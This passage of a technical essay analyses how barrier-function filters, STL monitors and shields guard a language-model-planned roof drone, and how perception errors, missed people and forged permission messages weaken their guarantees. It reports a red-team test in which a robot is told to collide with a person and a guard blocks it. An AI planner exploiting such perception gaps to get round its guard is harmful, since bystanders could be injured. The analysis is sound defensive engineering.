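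Their method allows "and" but not "or", and it does not allow one temporal operator inside another. It can express rule P and the deadline for a single visit to the window, but not the full rule L (never linger within 15 m of the window for more than 30 s), which has the nested form "always eventually". Rule A (do not enter the yard before permission) is awkward because no command to the drone can make the resident give permission. A program could treat the edge of the yard as an ordinary barrier and remove the barrier when the resident gives permission.

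Later methods handle more kinds of formulas. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (2022) adds support for "or". Marchesini and colleagues allow one level of nesting, as in their charging-station task, and prove that a drone with limited controls can stay within the changing safe set. Their proof requires a linear model of the drone, and they use the set to plan a flight instead of filtering someone else's commands.

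Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, cover all of STL. Their program computes a moving sphere with a centre $c(t)$ and a radius $r(t)$, such that any flight that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The barrier is then

$$b = 1 - \frac{\|x - c(t)\|^2}{r(t)^2}.$$

A simulated quadrotor used this method to patrol three sites around a building and return home. It reached each site within six to seven seconds of the last and returned home between seconds 48 and 50. On four standard tasks, the calculation took at most half a second, compared with 4.6 to 101 seconds for two conventional optimisation methods.

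But the sphere fixes the route and timing in advance. If the language-model planner chose another flight that also obeyed the rules, the filter would still pull the drone back into the sphere. This makes the method more useful for planning a flight than for guarding an independent planner. Das and colleagues leave explicit motor limits and hardware tests to future work.

*Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for limited controls when enforcing LTL rules, which specify order but not deadlines. The method splits a task into stages and computes a verified controller for each one before the flight. The paper demonstrates it on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor.

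### Wind, conflicts and getting stuck

Every guarantee in this section applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft. Guardrails models the F-16 as a single point and leaves out wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from its model.

An engineer can allow for a disturbance with a known maximum by adding a margin to the barrier condition, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas do. Suppose gusts can push the roof drone towards the roofer at up to 2 m/s. The filter subtracts this from the permitted approach speed, so with $k = 0.5$ the drone may not approach at all from 14 m away, and must fly outwards if it is any closer. The drone therefore loses 4 m of usable space. A stronger gust could still push it past the 10 m limit. That would make $h$ negative, and the barrier condition would then require the distance to increase until the drone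 was back outside the limit.

Several barriers can also leave no safe command. Suppose the drone is halfway between two people who are 24 m apart and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. With $k = 0.5$, one barrier requires it to fly north at 0.5 m/s or more, and the other requires the same speed south. The optimisation has no solution, even though the drone could escape by accelerating sideways at 4 m/s². If the people kept walking straight ahead, it would never come closer to them than about 10.6 m. The filter misses this escape because the barrier condition limits only how fast each distance is changing now.

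Guardrails avoids this kind of deadlock by taking the smallest margin and using one backup manoeuvre for every limit. In the example with two people, that manoeuvre could be the sideways escape. But someone has to find a single manoeuvre that satisfies every rule.

A filter can also keep the drone safe but leave it stuck. If the backup only stopped the drone at the boundary, the filter would give the backup's commands full weight there, and the pilot's commands would have no effect. With an earlier version of the racing-drone filter, the drone tended to get stuck near the boundary when the filter's model was wrong or a disturbance was large. Singletary, Swann and colleagues solved this by making the backup move the drone a short distance away from the boundary before stopping, which gives the pilot some control again.

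That remedy does not help if the gutter is directly behind the roofer. The planner keeps sending forward commands, the filter cancels them, and the drone waits in front of the roofer until its battery runs low. Molnar and colleagues note that most barrier filters respond only to the current state, so they can perform worse than methods that plan ahead. As with a simplex switch, the software has to report the intervention so that the planner can propose another route.

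## How perception errors weaken the guarantees

Monitors, backup controllers, shields and command filters all work from a *state estimate*, which is what the drone has computed about its own position and the objects and people around it. A guarantee proved for the state estimate holds in the real garden only if the estimate's error stays within the bound the engineer assumed.

Take rule P (stay at least 10 m from any person). Let $d$ be the true distance to the nearest person and $\hat d$ the estimated one, and suppose a proof shows that the drone always keeps $\hat d \ge 10 + \varepsilon$. If the estimate is never more than $\varepsilon$ metres too high, then

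$$d \;\ge\; \hat d - \varepsilon \;\ge\; 10.$$

If the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ for a moment, the proof doesn't cover that moment.

The same reasoning extends to a complete STL formula, as it did for the gaps between samples. If every margin is within 2 m of its true value, an estimated robustness above 2 m guarantees that the real flight satisfied the rule. Rule L limits each stay within 15 m of the neighbour's window to 30 s, so the timer could safely restart only once the drone's estimated distance from the window exceeded 17 m.

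On-off signals, by contrast, have no small errors. In rule A (do not enter the yard before permission), the permission signal is either 1 or −1, so a wrong value is off by 2. The signal's margin is never above 1, so no tightening can compensate for the error.

### A person who is not on the map

A program cannot measure the distance to someone the drone has not detected. In practice, it checks

$$\forall p \in \hat P:\; \hat d_p \ge 10,$$

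where $\hat P$ is the set of detected people. If the set is empty, the statement is true, because it contains nobody who could make it false. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. The robustness can be even more misleading. A program that takes the minimum of an empty list needs a default value, and an obvious choice is the sensor's maximum range. With a range of 100 m, the drone would report a comfortable margin of 90 m while flying straight at a roofer its camera had missed.

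In a trial of RoboGuard, the guard for ground robots, a rule was initially missing for the same reason. Ravichandran and colleagues told a real robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so the guard wrote no rule about people and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person and added them to the map, the guard wrote a rule against going to that person. It then blocked the planner's next command, which was to go there.

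The guard succeeded partly because the planner used the same map, so the planner could not send the robot to a person missing from that map. The roof drone lacks this protection, since a command such as "fly to the north gutter" can bring it within 10 m of the roofer even if neither the planner nor the guard has any record of the roofer.

Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their guard needs an accurate, up-to-date map, and that robot perception is often noisy and vulnerable to deliberate attack. A badly corrupted map would lead the guard to write the wrong rules. They treat protecting the perception system as a separate problem.

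### Wrong distances, labels and identities

A drone that has detected a person can still misjudge the distance. If the error can be up to 2 m, the 10 m threshold has to become 12 m. To leave enough room to stop, the backup controller would then have to take over from the planner at about 28 m from an approaching walker instead of 26 m.

Few sensors have a firm maximum error. If the error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m, any threshold leaves some risk:

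| Estimated distance (m) | Chance that the true distance is below 10 m |
|---|---|
| 12 | 16% |
| 14 | 2.3% |
| 16 | 0.13% |
| 18 | 0.003% |

These figures are for a single reading, and they assume that the drone had no earlier evidence about where the person was.

The drone can also underestimate an obstacle's size. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT drone planner that draws a box around each moving obstacle. The box can be too short if the sensors detect only one face of a long object, such as the end of a ladder on a roofer's shoulder. In the paper's proof, errors in position and size share one allowance. An allowance of 0.3 m covers a position error of 0.2 m together with 0.1 m of missing length, but not 0.2 m of each.

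A wrong label can be more dangerous than a wrong distance because it changes which rule applies. If the detector labels a crouching roofer as a chimney, the drone may still avoid a collision, but it will use the clearance for chimneys, perhaps 1 m. A similar mistake can occur when a person stays still, because the MIT tracker classifies anything that remains in one place for long enough as static. The planner could therefore treat a roofer who stopped to hammer in a row of nails as part of the house until the tracker detected movement again.

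Confusing two people affects the rule against following someone, which uses a separate timer for each person, but not rule P. Kondo and colleagues match each new detection to the nearest existing track and acknowledge that this can go wrong when paths cross. If the tracker swaps two passers-by, someone the drone has followed for 25 s may be given a timer that reads 5 s.

### Old readings and unexpected movement

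A measurement can be accurate and still out of date. If the drone flies at 8 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, a reading that is 0.3 s old overstates the distance by almost 3 m. An engineer can allow for this if the delay has a known maximum.

A planner also has to allow for where people will go next. The MIT planner does this by assuming a top speed for obstacles and avoiding everywhere they could reach. Looking $t$ seconds ahead, it keeps the drone's centre out of a box around the obstacle with a half-width of

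$$w_{\text{obstacle}} + vt + \varepsilon + w_{\text{drone}}.$$

In the real flights, the obstacles were about 0.3 m across and the drone about 0.9 m. The assumed top speed was 0.6 m/s and the error allowance 0.3 m. The half-width is therefore 1.5 m one second ahead and 2.1 m two seconds ahead.

The obstacles, including a person in one flight, moved at about 0.5 m/s. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s could move 0.9 m farther in one second than the speed assumption allows. Raising the assumed speed to 1.5 m/s would fix this but would increase the half-width at two seconds from 2.1 m to 3.9 m.

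Another approach is to replan when somebody moves, but that takes time. Silano and colleagues simulated a drone that hands tools to a worker on a power line. They assume that the worker stays still throughout a planned flight, and compute a new plan if the worker moves. In 50 simulated recoveries from disturbances, replanning took a median of about 0.75 s and at most 2.65 s, in which time a person could walk 4 m.

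### Why repeated frames help less than they seem to

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and misses a visible person in 5% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person for a full second would be $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

But consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the roofer is standing in front of a low sun, the backlight that hides them in the first frame will probably hide them in the tenth. Suppose the detector misses every frame in the 4% of approaches with such backlight, and about 1% of frames at random in the rest. The overall miss rate is still about 5% per frame, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now 4%.

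A test on unrelated photographs would give the same 5% in both cases. To measure how much repeated frames help, engineers have to test the detector on complete approaches and count how often it misses the person in every frame.

A second sensor helps more if it fails for different reasons. For example, a thermal camera may detect a backlit roofer whom a visible-light camera misses. If each sensor independently misses 5% of people, both miss the same person only 0.25% of the time. But if a chimney hides 1% of people from both sensors, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 1%.

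### Margins based on probability

Instead of assuming a maximum error, an engineer can choose a margin that is large enough with a given probability. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this for random disturbances to a robot's motion:

1. Design a controller that steers the robot back towards its planned path.
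2. Compute a tube around that path that contains the robot's real path with a chosen probability, such as 99.99%.
3. Tighten every predicate by enough to cover the tube. Goal areas shrink and obstacles grow.
4. Search for a path that satisfies the tightened formula.

The tube has to cover the whole path at once. Adding up a separate risk for each moment doesn't work in continuous time, because a flight contains infinitely many moments.

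A four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 trials, but this cannot confirm a success rate of 99.99%. A robot with a 94% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 50. The 99.99% figure depends on the noise model. The method addresses the robot's possible positions relative to its plan, so a narrow tube of positions is no evidence that the drone has found everyone in the garden.

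Silano and colleagues treated the person's position as random. They took a flight planned for one position and recalculated its robustness for 15,000 random positions, with a standard deviation between 0.35 and 0.87 m in each horizontal direction. Low robustness scores became more common as the positions became more spread out.

By the paper's own definition, the reported robustness of about 0.96 is the 80th percentile, so about 80% of the scores lie at or below it. The paper instead describes it as a score that the flight has an 80% chance of reaching. A safety engineer would need a figure from the low end of the distribution, such as the score that only 1% of the samples fall below.

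A Kalman filter can update such probabilities in flight by combining a prediction with noisy measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to track an unknown drone near no-fly zones. Radar, a camera and a radio sensor supply readings at different rates. The filter estimates the probability of each of several kinds of motion, including straight flight at a constant speed and turns at various rates.

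Their addition is to let STL robustness influence those likelihoods. As the drone approaches a no-fly zone, the filter changes how readily it switches from one kind of motion to another. It then predicts an ellipse that should contain the drone at each future step, and checks the rule with an allowance for the whole ellipse. The resulting risk score is

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{th}}}\right),$$

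where $\rho$ is the robustness and $\rho_{\text{th}}$ is a margin that counts as safe. If that margin is 20 m, a predicted robustness of 10 m gives a score of 0.5 and triggers an advisory warning. An alert follows at 6 m and a critical warning at 2 m.

Yan and colleagues report better position estimates and earlier warnings in experiments on an indoor tracking platform. But their filter ignores any correlation between the sensors' errors. Suppose two sensors, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, both put a person 12 m away. If their errors are independent, the chance that the true distance is below 10 m falls from 16% with one sensor to 8% with both. If both have the same error, the chance is still 16%, and the filter's estimate of 8% would be too low.

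Letting the rule influence the estimate also means that moving the no-fly zone on the map can change where the filter places the drone, even if the sensor readings are identical. This may be acceptable in a warning system meant to err towards caution. For rule P, it would be safer to estimate positions from the sensor data alone and add the caution afterwards, so that an investigator could separate the estimate from the added caution.

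### Unknown verdicts and checks on the sensors

A monitor can also report that its readings are not good enough to decide. With an error bound of 2 m, it replaces each distance with a range:

| Estimated distance (m) | Possible true distance (m) | Verdict on rule P at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 to 15 | satisfied |
| 11 | 9 to 13 | unknown |
| 7 | 5 to 9 | violated |

The same interval arithmetic handles both uncertainty about the drone's present state, which perception errors cause, and uncertainty about the rest of an unfinished flight, which leads to an "undecided" verdict. A cautious shield treats "unknown" as "violated" and moves the drone away.

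To account for missed people, the monitor needs a record of which areas the sensors have covered. If the drone has detected nobody but its camera has covered only half of the surrounding 10 m, the monitor should return "unknown". The range is still only as reliable as its error bound, and the monitor would still wrongly return "satisfied" if the drone failed to detect a person in plain view.

Another monitor can therefore check whether the perception system is working under the conditions in which engineers tested it. For the roof drone, it might check that:

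- the latest camera frame is less than 0.2 s old
- the image is sharp and not facing the sun
- no tracked person is moving faster than the assumed 1.5 m/s
- each new position is close to the one predicted from earlier readings
- new people first appear at the edge of the observed area.

The last check can reveal that the drone missed someone earlier. If a person suddenly appears 8 m away in space that the drone had marked as empty, they were probably there before. A monitor can also catch missed people by reversing the comparison in Schirmer's mannequin flights and looking for person-sized objects in the laser data that the camera has not labelled.

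Such checks cover only the causes of failure that engineers have thought of. The detector could miss a roofer in grey overalls on a grey roof, even in perfect light and with every check passing. The drone's response to a failed check also has to work without the failed sensor. If the camera is blinded, backing away could take the drone towards somebody else it can't see. Climbing to 25 m is usually the better choice because it relies on the altimeter and a map of branches and cables instead of the camera.

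### Treating unseen space as occupied

The MIT planner is more cautious about people the drone cannot see. It treats space the drone's sensors have not observed as occupied, and assumes that an obstacle could come out of it at top speed. This helps protect the roofer behind the chimney, where a larger distance margin or a better detector would not help.

Kondo and colleagues prove that a planned flight will not hit anything before the plan ends, provided five assumptions hold:

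- Obstacles stay below the assumed top speed.
- The error in their estimated positions stays within the allowance.
- Their estimated sizes are not too small.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the drone is not tracking is in unseen space.

The last assumption fails when an obstacle is in view but the tracker has not yet recognised that it is moving. The planner then does not account for the obstacle's movement.

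Simulations show how much depends on perception. The drone had to cross a 100 m course with 50, 100 or 200 obstacles, about two-thirds of them moving. Each success rate comes from ten runs:

| Number of obstacles | True obstacle positions supplied | Best result with onboard sensing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 60% |
| 200 | 100% | 40% |

The main cause of failure was late detection. The tracker often reported a moving obstacle too late for the planner to avoid it. The simulated camera had a narrow forward view, so a drone with all-round sensing might do better.

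A real drone with an all-round laser scanner made 12 flights among moving obstacles without a collision. In the four flights where an independent camera system measured the obstacle's position, the average estimation error was between 0.29 and 0.43 m, compared with an allowance of 0.3 m. It was largest for the walking person. The drone also typically strayed from its planned path by 0.21 to 0.57 m. The paper therefore states that the formal guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware".

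In one flight that nearly failed, the tracker first reported an obstacle only 1.2 s before the drone's closest approach. Over the next 2.5 s, 78% of attempts to replan failed, and the drone continued on its earlier plan. The onboard estimate placed the drone close enough to touch the obstacle, but they did not touch, so the estimate must have been wrong.

Press coverage can omit these qualifications. The summary of Kardoudi (2026), *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones*, describes the system as "guaranteeing collision avoidance". In the 12 flights, the drone avoided every obstacle even when the assumptions failed slightly, which is encouraging evidence about small errors. The flights are weak evidence for rule P, because the drone's task was to avoid contact and it passed within 1.33 m of the walking person, measured centre to centre.

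Treating unseen space as occupied would make rule P very restrictive. The drone would have to stay 10 m from every corner and chimney that could hide a person, which would rule out a close look at the chimney. It could fly round the chimney first to check for people, but that check would soon be out of date, because someone could walk 7.5 m into the checked space within five seconds of the drone looking away.

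### Blocked missions and false alarms

Every remedy that adds caution reduces the space where the drone can work. Suppose one person stands in the middle of a garden 40 m square. A circle around them with a 10 m radius covers 20% of the garden, and one with a 12 m radius covers 28%. With a 16 m radius, which cuts the risk from a single reading to about 0.1%, the circle covers half the garden.

How the planner applies a margin can matter as much as the margin's size. Kondo and colleagues compared two ways of allowing for movement, supplying the true positions of the obstacles in both. One let the margin grow with time, from small over the next half-second to larger further ahead. The other used the largest margin from the start. With 200 obstacles, the growing margin succeeded in all ten runs and the fixed margin in only three, because it left so little free space that the planner often struggled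 to find a path.

False detections also interrupt the mission. If a detector wrongly reports a person in one frame in 1,000, a five-minute flight at ten frames a second will contain about three false alarms. Requiring three consecutive detections would remove nearly all of them if they were random, but it would delay every true alarm by at least 0.2 s, during which the gap between the drone and a walker could shrink by almost 2 m. It would not prevent false alarms caused by an object such as a coat on a washing line, which could look like a person in every frame.

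For rule P, a false alarm usually delays the drone by a few seconds, while a person the detector misses could be injured, so the detector should favour false alarms. But if the drone retreats from the washing line every minute, its owner may switch the guard off. Flying slowly near the house is often a better compromise, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time without making the detector more prone to false alarms.

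### Errors that no margin repairs

A larger margin keeps the drone farther from people it has located, but the program can't apply a margin to a person missing from the map because it has no position to measure from. Conformal prediction, which sets margins from errors recorded on earlier flights, has the same limitation. A missed person has no estimated distance, so there is no distance error to record. Unless engineers count misses separately, the data will exclude the worst cases.

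The engineer can instead reduce the need to detect people. The drone could stay at 25 m, the height its backup controller climbs to, and descend only after the resident confirms that the roof and garden are empty. A human observer with a stop button could watch the descent. These measures also assume that the altimeter works, the resident has checked properly, and the observer is paying attention.

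Some rules depend on information that no sensor measures, such as the pilot's evaluation of flight conditions under the European A2 rule. Rule A has a similar problem, because a message forged in the resident's name changes the permission signal to 1, and the monitor and the shield will then both allow the drone into the yard. The engineer can require a digital signature from the resident's phone, but the signature identifies the phone, not the person holding it.
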